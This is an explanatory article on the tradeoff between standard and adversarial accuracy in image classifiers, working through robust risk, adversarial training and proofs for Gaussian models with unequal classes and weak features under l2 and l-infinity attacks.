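# The tradeoff between standard and adversarial accuracy in classification, and the effect of class imbalance

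## What standard accuracy, robust accuracy and class imbalance are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change a network's answer by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can train networks to resist such alterations, at least partly, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, which is the tradeoff between standard and adversarial accuracy.

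ResNet-50, a common image network, is a typical example of the tradeoff. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 classifiers, the ordinary version correctly classified 75.9% of test pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A version trained to resist small alterations to the pictures classified 66.1% correctly, but it still got 34.1% of a sample of 1,000 pictures right under attack. Ordinary networks did worse than resistant ones on that test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared other robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design and found average losses in standard accuracy of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack.

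### Standard and robust risk

Write x for an input, y for its correct class and f(x) for the class that a classifier f assigns to it. The standard risk of f is the probability of a mistake on an unchanged input:

standard risk = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Standard accuracy is one minus this. Robust risk brings in an attacker, who may add any perturbation δ to the input as long as its size, ‖δ‖, stays within a budget ε. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, define it as

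robust risk = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy, is one minus the robust risk: the share of inputs that f classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

For any classifier f, robust risk is at least as high as standard risk. The attacker can leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), so every ordinary mistake is also a robust mistake. Robust risk also counts inputs that f classifies correctly but that some allowed perturbation would make it misclassify. At ε = 0, the only allowed perturbation is δ = 0, so the two risks are equal. The robust ResNet-50 classified 670 of the 1,000 sampled pictures correctly when they were unchanged and 341 under attack, so the attack added 329 errors.

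This inequality compares two measurements of a single classifier, and it would hold even if one classifier were the best by both measures. The tradeoff, by contrast, concerns two classifiers. It is measured by the accuracy gap, which is the standard accuracy of the best standard classifier minus the standard accuracy of the best robust one. For ResNet-50 the relevant comparison is 75.9% against 66.1%, not 67.0% against 34.1%, which are the standard and robust accuracy of a single model. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models almost always report only the robust model's two accuracies and leave out the ordinary model, so readers can't see how much standard accuracy was lost.

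Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, but no test can try them all. Testers run attack programs and count the inputs still classified correctly. The result is best read as an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. On the same robust ResNet-50 with the same budget, a one-step attack left 44.5% of the sample correctly classified, a 100-step attack left 38.7%, and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, left 34.1%. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, made AutoAttack its standard test because overestimates were common.

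### What a budget allows

A perturbation budget depends on how size is measured. The two usual choices are the l2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate.

For an input with two coordinates, the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0.4) has an l2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an l-infinity norm of 0.4, so a budget of 0.5 permits it under either norm. The perturbation (0.5, 0.5) has an l-infinity norm of 0.5, which is within budget, but its l2 norm is about 0.71, which is over budget. The l2 budget allows any point in the disc of radius 0.5 around the input, and the l-infinity budget allows any point in the square that just encloses that disc.

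With more coordinates, the corners of the square lie much further from the centre. A computer stores a colour picture as three brightness values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 128 could end up anywhere from 120 to 136. A picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74.

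The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is a little over 2/255 per value when spread evenly over the image. But an l2 attacker may also spend the whole budget on a single value and move it by half its range, far more than an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. A robust accuracy figure therefore needs to come with its norm and budget. The common l-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart, and 4/255 on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four strong robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. The best of them, Swin-L, had 79.7% standard accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

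### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce an average loss L(θ, x, y), a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes. To get robustness, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss at the worst perturbation instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

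Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation, which is the trainer's. For each batch of pictures, the procedure starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value that has left the budget back within it. This attack, repeated for several steps, is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures, using their original labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

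A few steps uphill may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each picture they tested. The searches ended at different peaks of very similar height. This is decent evidence that other attacks using the same gradient information will seldom do much better, though an isolated higher peak could still exist. Adversarial training made their larger CIFAR-10 network more robust, with 45.8% of images still classified correctly under a 20-step attack, but standard accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

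### The Bayes classifier and the Gaussian model

A trained network's errors come partly from the data and partly from imperfect training. Theorists separate the two by assuming they know the data distribution exactly and working out the best possible classifier for it.

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard risk. At each input x it picks the class c with the largest value of Pr(y = c) · p(x | y = c), which is how common the class is multiplied by how densely its examples fall at x. Standard risk is an average over inputs, so making the best choice at each x also minimises the average. The optimal robust classifier has the lowest possible robust risk for a given distribution and budget ε. Robust risk cannot be minimised one input at a time, because whether an input counts as an error depends on the labels the classifier gives to all the points within ε of it. With three classes,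 the optimal robust classifier may even never predict one of them.

Much of the theory uses the two-class Gaussian model. Inputs of class +1 come from a normal distribution with mean μ, and inputs of class -1 from a normal distribution with mean -μ and the same covariance, meaning the same spread and the same correlations between coordinates. The share of class +1 is π. The log-odds against that class are

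q = ln((1 - π)/π)

so q is zero when the classes are equally common and positive when class +1 is the rarer.

The Bayes classifier takes a simple form here. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1. The density of class +1 at x, divided by the density of class -1, then works out to exp(2 x·μ), where x·μ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The classifier should answer +1 when π · exp(2 x·μ) is at least 1 - π, and taking logarithms turns this into

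x·μ ≥ q/2

Unequal class sizes affect the classifier only through its threshold. With a single coordinate and μ = 1, the threshold for equal classes is 0, halfway between the two means. If class +1 makes up 5% of the data, q is ln 19, about 2.94, and the threshold moves to 1.47, which is beyond the rare class's mean of 1.

### Class imbalance

A dataset has class imbalance when its classes differ in size. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, so a 95:5 split has a ratio of 19. Such splits are normal in fraud detection and medical diagnosis. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) notes that the small class in these fields is often the one people care about.

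Standard accuracy is a poor guide in these cases. It weights each class by its size, and on a 95:5 split it equals

0.95 × (accuracy on the majority class) + 0.05 × (accuracy on the minority class)

When the minority class is 5% of the data, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most five points. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) gives the extreme case: a classifier that always predicts the majority class scores 95% and identifies no minority examples.

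Balanced accuracy corrects this by taking the unweighted average of the per-class accuracies, so that each class counts equally. The always-majority classifier then scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Accuracy disparity directly measures the difference in performance between classes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, define it as standard accuracy on the majority class minus standard accuracy on the minority class. They compute it on unchanged inputs even for robust classifiers, so it shows which class has more ordinary errors, not which is easier to attack.

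The one-coordinate Gaussian example, with μ = 1 and a 95:5 split, shows how far these measures can disagree:

| Classifier | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Standard accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the majority class | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 100 points |
| Bayes classifier (threshold 1.47) | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% | 67.5 points |
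| Threshold at 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 points |

The Bayes classifier has the highest possible standard accuracy on this data, yet it misses about two thirds of the rare class. This happens because the classes overlap and the rare class contributes little to standard accuracy, not because of a failure in training. Moving the threshold back to 0 lowers standard accuracy by about 12 points but raises balanced accuracy by more than 18 points.

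### Three accounts of the conflict

Researchers disagree about why robustness reduces standard accuracy. One explanation is that the conflict lies in the data. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for some distributions, including the Gaussian model with unequal classes under l2 attack, no classifier minimises both standard and robust risk, however much data or computing power is available. Another is that adversarial training on limited data produces more complicated boundaries between classes, which generalise worse to new inputs. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this explanation as widely recognised. A third is that the conflict comes from the definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even where the correct answer changes.

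## The conflict as a fact about the data: unequal classes under l2 attack

Showing that the conflict lies in the data requires a proof, because experiments can't rule out that a better network would avoid it. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for Gaussian classes of unequal size by deriving the best classifier for standard risk and the best one for adversarial risk, and showing that the two differ.

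Take the two-class Gaussian model with independent coordinates of variance 1, write |μ| for the Euclidean length of μ, and let the attacker move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. All the information about an input's class is in its position along the line through the two class means,

t = x·μ/|μ|

In both classes, t is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is |μ| in class +1 and -|μ| in class -1. The Bayes threshold, x·μ = q/2, corresponds to t = q/(2|μ|).

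### The optimal robust classifier

Dobriban and colleagues prove that when ε is smaller than |μ|, the following classifier has the lowest possible robust risk:

f\*(x) = sign( x·μ (1 - ε/|μ|) - q/2 )

Here sign gives +1 for zero or positive numbers and -1 for negative ones. The factor in brackets is the only difference between f\* and the ordinary Bayes classifier. It makes f\* the Bayes classifier for a different pair of classes, with means μ' = μ(1 - ε/|μ|) and -μ'. Each mean has moved a distance ε towards the midpoint, so the classes overlap more. The threshold on t becomes q/(2(|μ| - ε)).

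The theorem also gives the lowest robust risk. Write B(m) for the Bayes risk when the class means lie at distance m from the midpoint:

B(m) = π Φ(q/(2m) - m) + (1 - π) Φ(-q/(2m) - m)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term counts errors on class +1 and the second counts errors on class -1. The lowest standard risk is B(|μ|), and the lowest robust risk is B(|μ| - ε).

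Dobriban and colleagues point out that leaving the means alone and increasing the imbalance from q to q/(1 - ε/|μ|) also gives the same classifier. Suppose class -1 is four times as common as class +1 and the budget is half of |μ|. The log-odds then double, from ln 4 to ln 16. The optimal robust classifier for this data is therefore the one that would have the highest standard accuracy if class -1 were sixteen times as common as class +1.

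When ε is at least |μ|, the attacker can shift both classes until they have the same distribution. No classifier can then do better than always predicting the larger class.

### A short proof

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a short argument for equal classes. The same argument works with the weights π and 1 - π.

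Take any classifier f, and imagine an attacker who pays no attention to it. This attacker adds the vector -εμ/|μ| to every input of class +1 and the vector +εμ/|μ| to every input of class -1. Both vectors have length ε, so the attack is within budget. The attacked inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution around μ', and those of class -1 follow one around -μ'. The share of them that f gets wrong is therefore the standard risk of f on data with means μ' and -μ'. Robust risk counts an error whenever any allowed perturbation causes one, so it can't be lower than the error rate under this particular attack:

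robust risk of f on means ±μ ≥ standard risk of f on means ±μ' ≥ B(|μ| - ε)

The last inequality holds because no classifier has a lower standard risk than the Bayes classifier. The argument holds for any classifier f, so the bound applies to both linear classifiers and deep networks.

It remains to show that f\* attains the bound. The boundary of f\* is flat and perpendicular to μ, so the shortest path across it from a correctly classified input of class +1 is in the direction -μ. If any perturbation of size at most ε crosses the boundary, then adding -εμ/|μ| does too. The same holds for class -1 with the direction reversed. No attacker does better against f\* than the simple one, so the first inequality is an equality. The second is also an equality, because f\* is the Bayes classifier for the means ±μ'. The robust risk of f\* is therefore exactly B(|μ| - ε), the lowest possible.

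Dan and colleagues take this last step from an earlier theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, which covers equal classes and a wider range of attacks. For an l2 attack with independent coordinates, the geometric argument is enough to prove the step without that theorem.

The proof also shows that f\* is the only classifier that reaches the bound, apart from changes on a set of inputs with probability zero, because any classifier that reaches it must have the lowest standard risk on the means ±μ'. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique in the same sense. So if the two have different thresholds, no classifier, however complicated, minimises both standard and adversarial risk.

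### Why equal classes escape the conflict

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and both thresholds lie at t = 0, halfway between the means. The same classifier then has the best standard accuracy and the best adversarial accuracy, and the accuracy gap is zero for every budget below |μ|.

When the classes are equal, choosing the robust classifier does not reduce standard accuracy, but its robust risk may still be far above its standard risk. With |μ| = 1 and ε = 0.5, the standard risk is 15.9% and the robust risk is 30.9%. With |μ| = 3 and ε = 1, they are 0.13% and 2.3%, a factor of about 17. Dan and colleagues find that the robust risk stays within a constant factor of the standard risk when ε is at most of order 1/|μ|, but that the ratio can be exponential in the number of coordinates when |μ| and ε are large.

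With unequal classes the threshold moves along μ by

q/(2(|μ| - ε)) - q/(2|μ|) = qε / (2|μ|(|μ| - ε))

This is positive when class +1 is rarer and negative when class -1 is rarer, so the boundary always moves towards the rarer class and leaves it less room.

Without an attacker, the ratio of the class densities at t is exp(2|μ|t), and the Bayes classifier predicts the rare class, +1, once the logarithm of this ratio reaches q, the log odds against that class. Under attack, an input observed at t may have started at t + ε if it belongs to class +1, or at t - ε if it belongs to class -1. The ratio of the densities at those two starting points is exp(2(|μ| - ε)t). Its logarithm grows more slowly with t, so the threshold must lie further out for it to reach q. When q is zero, the classes are equally likely and the threshold stays at 0.

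### An example with a 20% minority

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the theorem with |μ| = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Class +1 is the minority, and q is ln 4, or about 1.39. The formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Threshold on t | Standard risk | Robust risk | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% | 95% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% | 99% |
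| Always answer with the majority class | none | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 100% |

The accuracy gap of 2.5 percentage points comes entirely from additional errors on the minority class. On unchanged inputs, the optimal robust classifier correctly classifies 35% of the minority class instead of 62%, while its accuracy on the majority class rises by nearly four points.

At the Bayes threshold of 0.69, the two classes are equally dense once each is weighted by its size, so a small move in either direction trades one error for another without improving standard accuracy. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, the inputs on the edge of being vulnerable lie at 1.19 for the minority and 0.19 for the majority. The majority's weighted density at 0.19 is twice the minority's at 1.19, so raising the threshold slightly protects two majority inputs for every minority input it gives up. Raising it further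 continues to reduce adversarial error until the threshold reaches 1.39.

The constant classifier gives the same answer for every input, so an attack can't change its output, and its standard and robust risks are both 20%. The Bayes classifier has a higher robust risk, 20.8%. The optimal robust classifier improves on the constant classifier by only 1.4 points under attack, and it gets much of its robustness by behaving more like the constant classifier. Under attack, it gets 97% of the majority class right but only 19% of the minority class.

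A larger budget pushes it further in this direction. With |μ| and π unchanged, the accuracy gap is 0.4 points at ε = 0.25, 2.5 points at ε = 0.5 and 8.0 points at ε = 0.75. Minority accuracy falls across these budgets from 53% to 35% to 4%. As ε approaches |μ|, the threshold goes to infinity and the optimal robust classifier stops predicting the minority class.

How far apart the classes lie matters just as much. With |μ| = 3 instead of 1, the same 80:20 split and the same budget of 0.5, the threshold moves by less than 0.05 and the accuracy gap is about a thousandth of a percentage point. Even a budget of 2.5, which removes five sixths of the distance between the means, opens a gap of only one point. The theorem shows that a conflict exists whenever Gaussian classes are unequal, but the conflict can be far too small to notice. It becomes substantial when the classes overlap a good deal to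 begin with, or when the attacker can nearly close the distance between them. (How the gap changes with π is a separate matter, and it depends on how one measures accuracy.)

Dobriban and colleagues note that an attack of this kind has much in common with random noise, and they calculate how much Gaussian noise would make the ordinary classification problem as hard as the robust one. The variance of the added noise has to be |μ|²/(|μ| - ε)² - 1, which in the example is 3, or three times the original variance. Less noise, with variance ε/(|μ| - ε), or 1 in the example, is enough to move the ordinary Bayes threshold from 0.69 to the robust threshold of 1.39. An ordinary classifier trained on data with this smaller amount of noise added, then used on clean data, would therefore be the optimal robust classifier. Any other variance would put the threshold in the wrong place.

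### What the longer proof adds

The short proof finds the classifier with the lowest robust risk. With a longer argument, Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, some classifier with a single threshold on x·μ has a standard risk and a robust risk that are both no higher. So no curved boundary can come closer than these linear classifiers to combining the Bayes classifier's standard risk with the lowest robust risk.

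The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier, which divides the inputs into S₋, where it predicts -1, and S₊, where it predicts +1. An input of class +1 is an ordinary error if it falls in S₋ and a robust error if it falls within ε of S₋, since the attacker can then push it in. The robust risk therefore depends on how much probability a region gains when it expands by ε in every direction.

By Gaussian isoperimetry, a classical result about the normal distribution, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gain the least probability when they expand, among all regions with a given probability. A region with a ragged boundary, or one in several pieces, has more boundary across which an attacker can push inputs. So one can replace S₋ with a half-space H₋, the set of all inputs with t below some value c, where c is set so that H₋ has the same probability under class +1 as S₋.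 The ordinary error on class +1 stays the same, and the robust error cannot rise. In the same way, one can replace S₊ with a half-space H₊, the set of all inputs with t above some value d, that has the same probability under class -1 as S₊.

Because the two half-spaces are calculated separately, we must check that c is not smaller than d, which would leave the inputs between them without a label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, implies that H₋ has the largest probability under class -1 among all regions with the same probability under class +1. So under class -1, H₋ is at least as probable as S₋, while H₊ is exactly as probable as S₊. Since S₋ and S₊ together cover every input, the probabilities of H₋ and H₊ under class -1 add up to at least 1. The half-spaces must therefore meet or overlap, which means that d is no larger than c. Any threshold between d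 and c gives a proper classifier, and neither risk rises because removing the overlap only shrinks the two error regions.

Because the construction doesn't use ε, the same threshold classifier is at least as good as the original against every attack budget. This holds for each class separately, so the result doesn't depend on how heavily one weights the minority class.

This gives the whole Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers for which neither risk can fall unless the other rises. We need to consider only thresholds on t. In the example, standard risk is lowest at a threshold of 0.69 and robust risk at 1.39, and each rises as the threshold moves away from its minimum. Moving a threshold from outside this range toward it therefore lowers both risks, so the frontier consists of the thresholds from 0.69 to 1.39.

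Someone who cares about both risks can minimise a weighted sum of them. Dobriban and colleagues show that a single threshold is again optimal, though no simple formula gives it. In the example, weighting the two risks equally gives a numerical solution of 0.98, with a standard risk of 11.8% and a robust risk of 19.2%. Moving from the Bayes threshold to this one achieves nearly three quarters of the possible reduction in robust risk, with less than a quarter of the loss in standard accuracy at the robust optimum. Each risk is almost flat near its own minimum, so the first step away from the Bayes threshold barely raises the standard risk, and the last step towards the robust optimum barely lowers the robust risk. The accuracy gap describes the robust optimum, the end of the frontier where a given reduction in robust risk requires the largest loss of standard accuracy.

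Isoperimetry also says something about classifiers that are close to optimal. Dobriban and colleagues prove a result for data with a single coordinate and for classifiers whose regions are made up of intervals, each more than 2ε wide, with all their endpoints between -M and M. For these,

robust risk ≥ B(|μ|) + kτ [ π d₋² + (1 - π) d₊² ]

The numbers d₋ and d₊ measure how far the regions S₋ and S₊ are from half-lines. Each is the smallest probability, over all half-lines, that the region and the half-line disagree, computed under class +1 for S₋ and under class -1 for S₊. The factor τ is ε exp(-(M + |μ|)ε - ε²/2), and k is a positive constant whose value the theorem does not specify. The paper concludes that even an elaborate neural network must be essentially linear to be approximately optimal here.

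That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the inequality supports. The bound starts from the lowest standard risk, 11.2% in the example, but no classifier has a robust risk below 18.6%, so even the best classifier leaves a lot of slack. A smaller budget ε doesn't remove the slack, because the difference between the two minimum risks and the factor τ both shrink in proportion to ε. The theorem limits how far a nearly optimal classifier can differ from a single threshold, but the limit is strict only when the classes barely overlap.

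### Uniqueness and the distance between the boundaries

The accuracy gap is a clear measure only if there is one best robust classifier. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that there may be many, with different standard risks.

In one of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between -1 and 1, and class +1 has a probability of 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes threshold is 0, with a standard risk of 25%. For budgets ε up to 1/3, every threshold from -ε to ε minimizes the robust risk. With ε = 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 is therefore as robust as a threshold of 0, but its standard risk is 32.5%. This distribution creates no conflict between standard and robust accuracy, since the Bayes classifier is one of the optimal robust ones, but a researcher who found the threshold at 0.3 would still measure a loss of 7.5 points in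 standard accuracy.

In ordinary classification, a classifier is unique if any other equally good one differs from it only on a set of inputs with probability zero. This definition doesn't work under attack, because the attacker can move any input within ε of a single mislabelled point onto that point. Conversely, two classifiers can differ on a whole interval and still have the same robust risk. Suppose class -1 makes up 10% of the data and is spread evenly from -1/4 to 1/4, while class +1 is spread evenly over the rest of the range from -1 to 1. With ε = 0.15, predicting +1 everywhere has the lowest possible robust risk, 10%. Predicting -1 between -0.1 and 0.1 instead lowers the standard risk from 10% to 6% but leaves the robust risk unchanged, because the attacker can push every class -1 input out of that interval and no class +1 input into it.

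Frank calls two optimal robust classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if any relabeling of the inputs on which they disagree still gives an optimal robust classifier. The optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal robust classifiers are equivalent in this sense. In the strip example it is unique up to degeneracy, even though the standard risks differ, so this uniqueness alone doesn't determine the size of the accuracy gap.

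For equal Gaussian classes in one dimension, Frank proves that the optimal robust classifier is unique exactly when ε is less than |μ|, half the distance between the means. When ε is at least |μ|, always answering +1 and always answering -1 are different classifiers with the same robust risk of 50%. For unequal Gaussian classes, the short proof shows that the optimal robust classifier is unique at every ε. Only f\* reaches the bound when ε is below |μ|, and only the constant answer for the larger class reaches it when ε is |μ| or more. We therefore can't choose an equally robust classifier with better standard accuracy, so the 2.5-point gap in the example is unavoidable.

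Uniqueness also matters for adversarial training, where most of the usual losses are convex. Frank's follow-up, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), shows that for distributions with a density, driving the worst-case value of such a loss to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the robust risk to its minimum exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Unequal Gaussian classes meet this condition. The guarantee assumes that training can choose among all functions and that the distribution is known, so it doesn't cover learning from a finite sample.

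In most of Frank's examples, the optimal robust boundary lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. The exception is a pair of Gaussian classes with the same mean and different spreads. If the classes are equally common and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, an ε of 0.5 moves the boundaries from ±1.36 to ±2.35 and raises the standard risk by about five percentage points. Equal class sizes therefore prevent a conflict only when the classes also have the same spread.

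For Gaussian classes with equal spreads and unequal sizes, Frank remarks that the boundary must stay within ε of the Bayes boundary if each class, weighted by its size, is the denser one at its own mean. The 80:20 example meets this condition, but its boundary moves by 0.69 with a budget of 0.5. The remark relies on a proposition that also requires one weighted density to rise and the other to fall throughout some distance r on either side of the Bayes boundary, with ε no more than r/2. Gaussian densities do this only between the two means. In the example, r is the distance from the Bayes boundary to the minority mean, 1 - 0.69 = 0.31, so the proposition covers budgets up to about 0.15.

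The exact formula for the move gives the correct range. With class +1 the rarer,

qε / (2|μ|(|μ| - ε)) ≤ ε exactly when q/(2(|μ| - ε)) ≤ |μ|

The left side of the second inequality is the robust threshold, and |μ| is the minority's mean. So the robust boundary stays within ε of the Bayes boundary exactly when it hasn't passed the minority's mean, that is, when the optimal robust classifier gets at least half of the unchanged minority inputs right. In the example this holds for budgets up to 0.31, twice the largest budget the proposition covers.

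When the boundaries do stay within ε of each other, Frank bounds the loss of standard accuracy by 4εMK. Here M is the number of separate intervals the classifier assigns to class +1, and K is the highest value of either weighted density. For the 80:20 example with ε = 0.25, the bound is 32 percentage points, while the actual loss is 0.4 percentage points. The bound guarantees that the loss vanishes as the budget goes to zero, but it is much too loose to estimate the loss at a given budget.

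## The conflict as a fact about the data: weak features under l-infinity attack

Gaussian classes of equal size whose coordinates are independent and equally noisy usually create a conflict between standard and adversarial accuracy under l-infinity attack, though they create none under l2 attack. An l-infinity attacker can move every coordinate by the full budget at once, which is most damaging to a classifier that adds up weak evidence from many coordinates. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used this observation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) to give an early and influential proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

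### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = -1. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, and d weak ones. The reliable feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and -y otherwise. Each weak feature is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the others, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, a third of η, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The weak features together therefore predict the label better than the reliable feature does.

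An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes each feature's mean from ηy to -ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The accuracy of the averaging classifier falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or -1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this problem. For any budget of at least 2η,

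robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 - p) × standard risk

With p = 95%, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that predicts from x₁ alone gets 95% on both measures, the highest robust accuracy the bound allows at that standard accuracy.

The proof compares two error rates on unchanged inputs. Let A be the error rate when x₁ and the weak features both point to the correct class, and B the error rate when the weak features do but x₁ doesn't. Then

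standard risk = pA + (1 - p)B

After the attack the weak features point to the wrong class. If x₁ is right, the input looks like an unchanged member of the other class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. The classifier gives the true label only if it would misclassify such an input, which has probability B. If x₁ is wrong too, the input looks like a typical member of the other class, and the classifier gives the true label with probability A. So

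accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 - p)A

Since p is at least 1/2, the terms with A and B are each at most p/(1 - p) times the corresponding term in the standard risk, which proves the bound. To resist the attack, a classifier has to follow x₁ whenever it disagrees with the weak features, but on unchanged inputs x₁ is usually wrong when they disagree.

More data doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on sample size. Tsipras and colleagues also analyze a linear support vector machine (a classifier trained to keep inputs at a margin from its boundary) in this data model, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 97.5%. Ordinary training gives it over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it ignore every weak feature, so both accuracies equal p.

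An attacker can make the weak features useless with a budget of η, half of 2η, by moving their means to zero in both classes. Only x₁ then carries information about the label, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p. A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves this accuracy.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because the altered input is usually more likely to belong to the other class. Whether a classifier should still give its original answer depends on the definition of robustness.

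### The experiments on images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the budget. They then trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness, as the model predicts.

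For deep networks they measured the loss of accuracy but not its cause. These are their results on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attack, where the ordinary network had 92.2% standard accuracy:

| Budget | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
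| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Mixing unaltered images into the training batches at a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On MNIST, small budgets barely changed standard accuracy, but a budget of 0.3 lowered it from 99.3% to 97.4%.

The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy also depended on the size of the training set. It improved accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but the advantage shrank as more were added and then became a loss. A shortage of data alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern, although even the full datasets are finite.

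The theorem covers one artificial distribution and does not show that photographs are similar. In the conference version of the paper, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote that "there exists an inherent tension" between robustness and standard accuracy. In a later revision, they changed this to "may exist", which fits the evidence better. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) goes further and argues that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic".

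### Soft-thresholding the means

In the two-class Gaussian model, we can determine exactly which features a robust classifier should drop. Suppose again that the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and that a linear classifier predicts +1 when w·x ≥ c. An l-infinity attacker does the most damage by moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

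Scale w to Euclidean length 1. Under attack, the mean of w·x is then m in class +1 and -m in class -1, where

m = Σ (wᵢμᵢ - ε|wᵢ|)

The robust risk is lowest when m is as large as possible. A weight with the same sign as μᵢ contributes |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| - ε) to the sum. If |μᵢ| is smaller than ε, this is negative for any weight other than zero, so the classifier should ignore the coordinate. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| - ε. The optimal weights, up to scale, are therefore

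νᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| - ε, 0)

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding: it moves every mean towards zero by ε and stops at zero. The optimal robust classifier is

f(x) = sign(x·ν - q/2)

The bias q/2 is the same as in the Bayes classifier, which uses μ in place of ν. The lowest robust risk is B(|ν|), the Bayes risk for classes with means ν and -ν. All this assumes that ε is smaller than the largest |μᵢ|. If ε is larger, the attacker can make the two classes identical.

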